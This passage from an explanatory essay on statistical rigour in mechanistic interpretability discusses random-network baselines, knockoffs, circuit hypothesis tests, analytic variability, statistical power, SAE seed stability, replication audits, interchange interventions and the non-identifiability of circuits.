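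With a strictly random encoder or decoder, the SAEs reconstructed about 60% of the variance. Their score for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Trained SAEs clearly beat the strict baselines on both measures.

The exception was predicting a concept from the single best feature. At one setting, SAEs with a random decoder matched trained ones, with an accuracy of 0.70. This is less surprising because the encoder, which determines when features fire, was still trained. With a random encoder, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

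### Controlling false discoveries among features

Researchers who search a large dictionary for features related to a concept can limit the false discovery rate with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that researchers generate without looking at the labels. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M.

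Enkhbayar trained one classifier on the features and their knockoffs together and calculated

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight the classifier gives feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight it gives the knockoff. If a feature adds no information about sentiment, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features at or below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones lie at or above $t$. The method selects features above the smallest threshold $t$ for which

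$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

With $q = 0.1$, it selected 129 of the 512 most active features. The inequality holds only if at most 11 features had equally large negative values.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because a feature can miss the threshold when there is too little data or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee behind the 25% figure depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero.

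Even a perfect guarantee would cover only the association between features and labels. If a feature in a random network fires on "terrible", it really is associated with sentiment, so it should pass. Neither knockoffs nor random networks can replace the other, because knockoffs account for the number of features tested and random networks help show what training added.

### Testing circuits against random circuits

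For circuits, the natural comparison is a random part of the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six published circuits this way. Two came from networks whose weights researchers had written to carry out a particular program, so the correct circuit was known. The others were the induction circuit, the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, one for completing descriptions of computer code, and one for choosing a year later than a given year.

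Three strict tests ask whether a circuit is ideal:

- **Equivalence**: the circuit and the full network outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence**: with the circuit ablated, performance has no statistical relation to the full network's performance.
- **Minimality**: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path added to it.

The two built-in circuits passed all three tests, which were equivalence, independence and minimality. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the code circuit passed only minimality, and the other two passed none. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years without making it less faithful. However, passing equivalence or independence is weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no discrepancy, which is more likely with a small sample.

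Two easier tests compare the circuits with random ones. The circuits for names and years were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's connections. For all four discovered circuits, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating the same number of connections elsewhere in the network. These circuits are not arbitrary, but the one for years beat the random circuits even though it had about twice as many connections as it needed.

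### Better methods or better statistics

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes for these problems so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. The paper makes this point against the view, which some researchers may hold, that the problems are a series of faults in particular methods and that better methods will fix them.

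The evidence partly supports both sides. Korznikov and colleagues also trained four kinds of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the simplest setting, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one recovered just 3. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. A better method solved the problem here, which no correction to a p-value would have done. But when some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered only 43%.

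The researchers could tell that TopK was better because they knew the true features. For a real model they would have to rely on benchmarks, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that many of these are poor. At one setting, two benchmark scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. Only 7 of 34 measures could reliably distinguish similar SAEs. The most reliable benchmark differed from an older version mainly in using 113 datasets instead of 5 and in cross-validating its probes, so the improvement was largely statistical. However, no null model can turn a probe's accuracy into evidence that the network uses the information the probe decodes.

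### Why a random network is easy to beat

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a trained network may beat random ones for many reasons besides the proposed mechanism. For example, the final layers of Pythia-160M might hold information about which country a place is in, but not where in the country it is. A probe could then give every place the coordinates of its country's centre and beat the random layers, even though the network had no map. Incompatible explanations can also all pass this test, as with the two pathways that are each enough to produce the output.

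A harder test uses a null model that has the ability but lacks the mechanism. To test the claim that a model identifies Texas as an intermediate step when it names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher could train a second network to memorise the capital for each city, without training it on which state the city is in. If the same analysis finds a "Texas" step in that network too, finding one in the original model is no evidence of two-step reasoning.

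## Analyst choices, sample size and replication

A good null model protects against some false positives, but a researcher still must choose how to process the data, what to measure and where to set the threshold. Competent researchers may choose differently and reach different conclusions from the same data. Brain imaging researchers have measured how often this happens, and neural network researchers have begun to do the same.

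### Seventy teams, one dataset

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task. No two teams processed the data the same way.

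*The Failure of Blobology* lists the share of teams that answered yes to each of nine questions. It was 84% for one question and about 6% for some others, but for five of the nine it was between 20% and 40%. On the first question, 26 of the 70 teams said yes, so two teams picked at random would disagree 47% of the time. The highest possible figure, from an equal split, is 51%.

Teams sometimes disagreed even when their statistical brain maps were highly correlated, so part of the disagreement probably arose in late steps such as setting a threshold. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running and reporting several analyses of the same data.

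### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for a circuit in GPT-2 small, using the familiar task with Mary and John. Mahale varied seven choices: how to score connections, what to replace an ablated activation with, how to corrupt the prompts, how to measure performance, where to set the threshold, how to word the prompts, and which random seed to use for sampling them. Every option came from published software.

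Mahale preregistered 18,480 combinations, publicly fixing the plan before running the analyses. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim, of the kind a company might file to explain its system under the EU's AI Act. The claim gave the part of the network where the circuit mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed). The flip rate is the probability that two different analyses lead to different claims:

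$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses and $n_c$ is the number that led to claim $c$. If six of ten analyses lead to one claim and four to another, the flip rate is $F = 1 - (30 + 12)/90 = 0.53$. In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2%. The maximum, if all nine claims had been equally common, was about 89%.

The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Both claims could be accurate, although Mahale says they contradict each other. Of the 3,107 analyses behind the early-layer claim, 2,692 had circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. A circuit that large could contain a sparse late-layer circuit.

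It is fairer to compare circuits with equal numbers of connections. When Mahale compared only such circuits and reduced the claim to early, middle or late, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This was still above the preregistered limit of 20%, and it averages over very different cases. The table gives flip rates for the full claim at four of the ten sizes, alongside those for random circuits of the same size.

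| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every attention head and feed-forward layer, so they always lead to the same claim. The discovered circuits also agreed completely at the two largest sizes. Disagreement about small circuits, which researchers usually want, is therefore higher than the 27.1% average.

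These large circuits also distort the overall comparison with random circuits. When size was not controlled, random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%) than discovered ones. Among circuits of equal size, the rates were 42.3% for random circuits and 27.5% for discovered ones, so the discovered circuits contain information about the task.

Standardising a single choice would not solve the problem. Standardising the performance measure helped most, but the flip rate was still 59.4%. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

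The study covers one model, one task and one software library. Mahale planned to repeat it on Pythia-160M but had not done so by August 2026. More than half of the analyses that produced a circuit used the same performance measure, because the threshold eliminated most of the others. The flip rate also gives every surviving combination equal weight, but researchers prefer some methods to others. Unlike the figures from the 70 imaging teams, the 73.2% rate therefore does not estimate how often two real researchers would disagree.

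### Different circuits for one computation

Disagreement about which connections belong to a circuit matters less if the different circuits do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a version of the induction task that puts unrelated words between the two copies of the sequence. They drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. With three sets of prompts for each condition and five Pythia models, they found 75 circuits.

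In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits had little to do with word frequency. Circuits for different frequency ranges had an average overlap of only 0.37, and circuits from different sets of prompts in the *same* range had an overlap of only 0.39. The low overlap between ranges is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

The researchers then added the connections found in only one condition to the core that all five conditions shared. These connections improved performance in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from. In the four larger models, a circuit made only of connections found in at least three conditions did almost as well as the full circuits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

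Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method can detect different mechanisms when they exist. They trained small transformers to either copy the answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that copying and recall depend on different components. The connections specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

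Their interchange interventions are weaker evidence. When they replaced a prompt's activations with those from another frequency range, the output followed the new activations at least 94% of the time in the larger models. But this worked best late in the network (at layer 23 of 24 in one model), where the answer may already be present. The result shows that the models store their answers in the same format for rare and common words, but they may compute those answers differently.

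Mahale's reply to this study is that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether they got a prompt right or wrong, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' errors were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015.

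The same correction weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' own arguments, which is that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts. Two circuits that are each right on 88% of prompts would agree on 79% even if their errors were unrelated, and two that are each right on 96% would agree on 92%. Their case depends much more on the transfer of connections between conditions.

A kappa near zero doesn't show that the circuits use different mechanisms, either. Mahale's least accurate circuits were right on only about half of the prompts and may be incomplete pieces of one mechanism. The most accurate were right on about 95% and still had a kappa below 0.05, but their few errors may depend on details of the ablation.

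The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the prompts and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly varied the method. A useful next step would be to run the transfer tests on Mahale's circuits to see whether the accurate ones share a core that can do the task.

### Small samples of people

Researchers who analyse their data sensibly can still be wrong because they have too little of it. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect if the effect exists. *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) found that neuroscience studies have very low power on average. It estimated the power of 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses, using each study's sample size and the effect size in its meta-analysis, and the median was 21% (Replication Index, *Power Failure in Neuroscience*, 2014).

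Low power makes positive results less trustworthy. Suppose 200 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and researchers test each one with 21% power and a 5% false positive rate. They will confirm 42 true hypotheses and 40 false ones, so only about half of their positive results will be correct. With 80% power they would confirm 160 true hypotheses and the same 40 false ones.

Low power also leads researchers to overestimate the real effects they find. At 21% power, the true effect is about 1.15 standard errors, but an estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 70% too large.

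Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, examined studies that look for correlations between people's traits and brain measurements. Such studies need large samples if the correlations are weak and the researchers test many of them. For example, a single test of a true correlation of 0.1 needs about 780 people for 80% power. Correcting for 50,000 tests raises that to about 3,300.

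Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (2023) that smaller samples can be enough for a model that combines signals from many brain regions. The necessary sample size therefore depends on the kind of claim as well as the strength of the effect.

### Prompts, seeds and models

A network researcher can often generate thousands of prompts with little effort, but more prompts only add statistical power for claims about how one network handles prompts of that kind. The researcher has to train the SAE again from other random seeds to show that a feature is not an accident of one training run, and test other models to show that a mechanism is common among language models.

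Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varies from one prompt to another. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. With $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of the average effect is then $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ of the mean, or 5% for 100 prompts. This is precise enough to identify a strong connection, but a connection close to the threshold for inclusion may still enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

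A popular fast approximation of these effects was noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. It therefore needs at least four times as many prompts to reach the same relative precision.

Méloux and colleagues also repeated circuit discovery on 100 datasets, each made by drawing prompts from the original with replacement. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Overlap was higher, at 0.79, when they generated new datasets instead. This is surprising if sampling error is the main problem, because new datasets of the same size should vary at least as much as resampled ones.

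The proposed limit is useful for claims about individual connections, but it would rule out circuits that work well. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for the same frequency range often shared fewer than half of their connections, yet they performed about equally well on each other's prompts. Researchers should report both how much the circuits overlap and how well each one performs on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues also caution that collecting more data may not narrow the candidates to a single circuit, because several incompatible circuits may fit any amount of data.

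For seeds, the best evidence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same text in the same order and only the random starting weights different. Each SAE had 16,384 features. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. If feature $i$ reappears in $X_i$ of the other 95 SAEs, its estimated probability of reappearing is

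$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

About 52% of features were stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05. The unstable features fired less often, and many responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

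The unstable features still had some structure. As a group, they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and these dimensions were similar across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same subspace but divide it into features differently, as two maps of a city can use grids set at different angles.

They tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 features that lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

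A researcher who finds an interesting feature should therefore look for it in SAEs trained with other seeds. If the feature is repeatedly missing but its subspace is still present, the researcher may still be able to make a claim about the subspace, but not about that feature. This check also helps to distinguish features of trained networks from those of random networks, which convincing labels can't do. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across seeds.

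For claims about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models. Mahale's 15,840 analyses all concern one network, just as a thousand tests of Molaison's memory would concern one patient. Bayat Makou and colleagues used five models, but all belong to the same family and were trained on the same text.

Testing only a few models also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Bayat Makou and colleagues' method distinguished the two rules in all six of the small transformers they tested. If the method worked on only 60% of such networks, it would still succeed on all six about 5% of the time.

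### Re-running, preregistration and auditing

Before testing a result on new prompts or models, another researcher might rerun the original code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to do this for 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one of the agent's reproducibility checks.

That figure sounds worse than it is, partly because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects and people wrote the other ten. The checks also covered faults such as repetitive code, and a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Human experts agreed with the agent's judgements more than 80% of the time, but the experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert judge.

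Some of the faults were serious, though. One human-written project had no code for two of the experiments in its paper. An AI-written project reported a correlation of 0.66 without disclosing that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72. Another reported that its results "strongly supported" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

Rerunning working code only reproduces the original researcher's choices. Preregistration prevents researchers from changing those choices after seeing the results, and it can make unwelcome findings harder to hide. Mahale, for example, had to report that a preregistered prediction failed. But preregistering one analysis can't show whether another reasonable analysis would give a different answer. The 70 imaging teams all tested hypotheses fixed in advance and still disagreed.

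*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs a way to settle such disagreements. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a paper at any time. The community would turn the most useful lessons into minimal guidelines for auditors, and software would trace which claims depend on which evidence. They answer the objection that standards might restrict a young field by saying that the guidelines would stay open to revision. They haven't yet tested the platform, and it would depend on researchers doing checks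 that currently earn them little credit.

Mahale offers auditors a more definite rule. A company would list every analysis that a competent researcher could defend, run them all, and file an explanation only if a large enough share of them supported it. The study's most lenient threshold was 80%, and the most common claim about GPT-2 small reached only 41.1%. However, a company could raise its score by leaving out methods that don't support its explanation, and a critic could lower it by adding poor ones, so an independent body should approve the list before anyone runs the analyses.

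## What full access to the weights changes

Several analyses can agree and still be wrong. Researchers can check whether a method gives the right answer by trying it on a system they already understand, as Jonas and Kording did in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out all its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it running old video games and record all 3,510 transistors at every moment.

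### Damage to a chip

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" disabled each of a processor's transistors in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. After disabling each one, it tested whether the processor could still draw the first frame of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
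| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs would, by the usual logic, be a "Donkey Kong transistor". That transistor and one that only *Space Invaders* needs would together form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading". Transistors form simple parts such as adders, which any program can use, and a transistor that only one of three games needs may well be necessary for a fourth.

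The way they disabled the transistors may have added to the problem. A transistor stuck on sends false signals, and replacing an activation with zero can do the same. Those signals may have caused some games to fail that could have run without the transistor.

Recording the chip's activity was no more helpful. Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five published examples was directly involved in setting that brightness. A standard method for simplifying recordings did pick out the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal, which are real but explain little about how the chip computes.

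Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that a chip is unlike a brain, but point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel, and brains can often compensate for damage. The chip has one type of transistor, few modules and no randomness, so a method that fails on it gives little reason for confidence when researchers apply it to a brain.

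This is a good answer to the objection that brains are more complicated, but the chip is also unusual because it is a general-purpose machine. The instructions for *Donkey Kong* came from a game cartridge, so no damage to the processor could have shown where they were stored. A language model's weights contain both particular facts and operations that serve many tasks, and ablation may be better at finding the facts. Jonas and Kording also think their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as addition. Network researchers can get closer to this by writing prompts for one narrow task.

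In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) ablated every neuron and every connection, one at a time, in a small neural network that played *Space Invaders*. Before ablation, the network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Ablating neuron 0, which also removed its connection to itself, hardly changed the score, but cutting that connection alone did more damage than cutting any other connection.

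When they instead averaged over many combinations of ablations, using Shapley values, neuron 0 ranked as the most important. They traced the largest contributions to connections through which two neurons inhibit themselves and each other. A neuron that can no longer inhibit itself may disrupt the network more than a silent neuron does. The researchers had complete access to this network, but ablating one neuron at a time still gave them the wrong ranking.

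### Problems that access removes

Access does solve several problems that neuropsychologists have had to work around.

| With patients | With a network | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An injury or a surgeon's needs determine where the damage is | The researcher chooses exactly what to ablate | The researcher may choose and test components on the same data |
| Scanners record a noisy part of the activity | The researcher can read every activation exactly | Results still vary from prompt to prompt |
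| No two injuries are identical | The researcher can repeat any ablation on a fresh copy | All the copies together are still one case |
| The brain relearns and reorganises | The weights stay fixed | Later components may compensate within the run (self-repair) |
| Nobody measured the patient's abilities before the injury | The intact network can run the same prompts | The prompts may not isolate the ability |

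Molaison's case shows how much it matters to know the full extent of the damage. Scientists discovered the lesion in his prefrontal cortex only after his death. Someone who ablates an attention head knows they have removed nothing else.

Researchers can also make predictions from the weights before running any prompt. Liu and Deng calculated which output words each feature of a sparse autoencoder makes more likely. They also calculated which input words should activate each feature, by multiplying the direction the feature reads by the model's input vectors for words. In Llama-3.1-8B, very few features in the earliest layers promoted a coherent set of output words, but more than half did in the last layer. Features that respond to coherent sets of input words were common in early layers and rare in later ones. These calculations cover only a feature's direct links to words, so a feature that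 affects the output through later layers may look meaningless.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and change a network's variables perfectly, which is impossible for brains, economies or the weather. They add that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but we lack a simpler description that people can follow and that is still true of it.

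### Swapping values to test an algorithm

An interchange intervention tests such a description by giving a component the activation it has on another input. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers correctly. A researcher thinks that it adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if they make 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits. The researcher also thinks that a certain component holds the carry. The carry is 1 in 17 + 25, because 7 + 5 = 12, and 0 in 30 + 47.

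The researcher runs the network on 17 + 25 but replaces the component's activation with its activation from a run on 30 + 47. The network's answer depends on what information the component holds.

| What the component holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The carry | 32 |
| The ones digit of the answer | 47 |
| The whole answer | 77 |
| Nothing the network uses | 42 |

An ablation would show at most that the component matters. The answer 32 is evidence that the component holds the carry, because adding 17 and 25 without the carry gives 32. The researcher should also try swaps that are expected to change nothing. The carry in 48 + 36 is also 1, so swapping in the activation from that sum should leave the answer at 42. If the answer changes, the component holds something besides the carry.

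Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. It needs a baseline. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so the probability that two random sums have the same carry is

$$0.45^2 + 0.55^2 = 0.505.$$

In those cases the algorithm predicts no change. A component that the network ignores would therefore score about 50%.

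The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if its predictions hold for every intervention on its variables. More exactly, some translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states must give the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then make the matching change in the algorithm. The algorithm can leave out most of the network's detail, as long as it correctly predicts the effects of changing the parts it describes.

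Networks rarely store a variable such as the carry in dedicated neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a rotation of the activations, called an alignment map, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

### Tests with known answers

Interpretability researchers know the correct circuit in a few networks, as they do for the 6502, because someone built or trained those networks to use it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which includes one such network and several ordinary language models whose correct circuits nobody knows. For the ordinary models, the benchmark ranks methods by how far their circuits' faithfulness is from 1, averaged over nine circuit sizes that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the connections.

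*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score. The table shows three fast methods that use gradients to estimate how important each connection is. The last column is for GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John.

| Method | Score on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from full faithfulness (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
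| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Single gradient, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradients averaged over changes to the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Gradients averaged over changes to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

All three methods clearly beat random scores, so they find real structure. But the second method in the table produces far more faithful circuits than the first, yet recovers the known circuit less well. Faithfulness may therefore be a poor guide to whether a method has found the right connections. This evidence comes from only one known circuit, though, and the faithfulness test replaced activations with values from another prompt, which puts a method based on averages at a disadvantage.

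A method that works on one model may not work on another. On the same task, a method that scores whole paths through the network came within 0.02 of full faithfulness on GPT-2 but was 0.57 away on Qwen-2.5, where random scores were 0.72 away.

MIB also tests how well methods find the variables of an algorithm. DAS did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons. DAS has an advantage here because it is trained to find the specific variable being tested, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without any information about that variable.

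### No agreed unit

The MIB result matters because many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide the natural units of a network. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random seed used in training, and only about half of those in Gerasimov and colleagues' autoencoders reappeared reliably with a different seed. Researchers still use neurons, attention heads, connections and subspaces as units too. The choice of unit can change the conclusion, as it did for neuron 0.

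Vilas and colleagues object that researchers often choose a unit because earlier studies used it, and recommend starting from a theory of the task instead. For example, psychologists had long thought that listeners must divide speech into segments. Neuroscientists made progress on how the brain does this when they turned from detailed wiring to the rhythms of large groups of neurons. Jonas and Kording similarly conclude that they could have searched the chip for an adder if they had known that processors contain them.

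### Many explanations for one network

Even with a fixed unit and perfect measurements, the evidence may fit more than one explanation, which statisticians call a failure of identifiability. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this failure in networks small enough to check the possible circuits one by one. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

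There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two directions:

- **Starting from circuits**, they found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly with everything else removed. Each had 536 consistent interpretations on average, about 45,500 in total.
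- **Starting from algorithms**, they tested two and found 159 ways to match their variables to neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Both algorithms passed.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and their neurons.

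The totals probably exaggerate the problem. A circuit qualified if it was sufficient by itself, so the two interchangeable pathways in the earlier example would count as three circuits, one for each pathway and one for the pair. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several operations at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four operations. Still, the second search used interventions as well as the network's answers, and it also did not narrow the candidates to one algorithm.

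The problem also appeared in a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count the candidate circuits in a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

Researchers who only want to predict and control a network's behaviour may not mind having several explanations of it, since these may be equally useful. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions in every case. The comparison is imperfect because two circuits may agree only on the inputs and interventions that someone has tried. A safety researcher who wants to know how a model will respond to an unfamiliar prompt therefore needs to know which circuit is right. With full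 access to the weights, researchers can test two explanations by carrying out an intervention on which they disagree.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS normally uses a rotation, which assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. Some variables seem to be stored in other ways, which more flexible maps could capture. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

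The proof rests on five assumptions, and two of them explain most of the result. One is that every input produces different activations in every layer. The activations then work like a serial number, from which a flexible map can identify the input and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. The other is that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer. After a swap, the map can therefore look up the answer the algorithm predicts and choose activations that produce it. The map does all the work, and the network only has to keep its inputs apart. (The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it solves the task.)

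Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't guarantee this. They used the task with two names and an algorithm whose only variable is the order in which the names appear. A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. By contrast, the accuracy of rotations in a model with 410 million parameters rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, and came close to 100% only at the end.

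The flexible maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that were not in the training data, which suggests that the maps had memorised facts about particular names. Researchers can guard against this by training the map on some names and testing it on others, and by running the same procedure on a network with random weights. Arad and colleagues report that one team improved its scores with non-linear maps. This result is more credible because MIB's hidden test set for this task already uses new names, though a comparison with random networks would still help.

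Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem but solves only part of the problem. Earlier studies sometimes found accuracy above chance in random networks even with simple maps. Rotations will also miss any variable that the network stores in a curved or otherwise irregular way. Sutter and colleagues think their results favour the view that this network stores name order along straight directions, but admit they can't justify this formally.

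### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Many researchers would prefer the smallest circuit that explains a behaviour, but it may be impossible to find. The version of GPT-2 small that Mahale analysed has 32,491 connections. There are about $4 \times 10^{38}$ ways to choose ten of them, and $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits of all sizes.

A problem with a huge number of possible answers can still be easy if a clever method avoids checking each one. A computer can instantly sort a list of 100 names, which has more than $10^{157}$ possible orders. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed whether similar shortcuts exist for finding circuits. Méloux and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that many circuit searches are inherently hard. Such results usually concern the worst case, so the search may be easier in some trained networks.

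In practice, researchers score each connection separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. They can quickly check that the resulting circuit works on a set of prompts, but they can't quickly check that no smaller circuit would work. For example, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the published circuit for choosing a later year without making it less faithful. Claiming that a circuit is sufficient is therefore much safer than claiming that it is minimal.

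### Modularity, subtractivity and universality

Neuropsychologists have to assume that the mind has separable components, that damage removes or impairs components without adding new ones, and that healthy people share one cognitive architecture. Researchers with full access to a neural network's weights can test all three assumptions on the network.

**Modularity** holds for some tasks and not for others. In Saha and colleagues' small networks, two unrelated tasks could be separated cleanly, but two tasks that both required a comparison could not. Sometimes the separation appeared only in subspaces, not in sets of neurons. This fits neuropsychology fairly well, because the components it looks for need not occupy one area of the brain, as *From Action to Cognition* points out. There is less evidence for large language models, since nobody has run a complete double dissociation test on them.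 Researchers should test for modularity in each pair of tasks rather than assume it.

**Subtractivity** holds more reliably in networks than in patients, but only in the narrow sense that every intact component still computes the same function of its inputs. Those inputs change, so, as the counterweights showed, the damaged network doesn't behave like the original minus one component's contribution. Fakhar and Hilgetag found two neurons whose removal improved the network's score, and a few pairs in which a second ablation restored performance that the first had disrupted. If someone trains the network further after an ablation, even the narrow assumption fails, because the remaining weights can adapt as a brain does.

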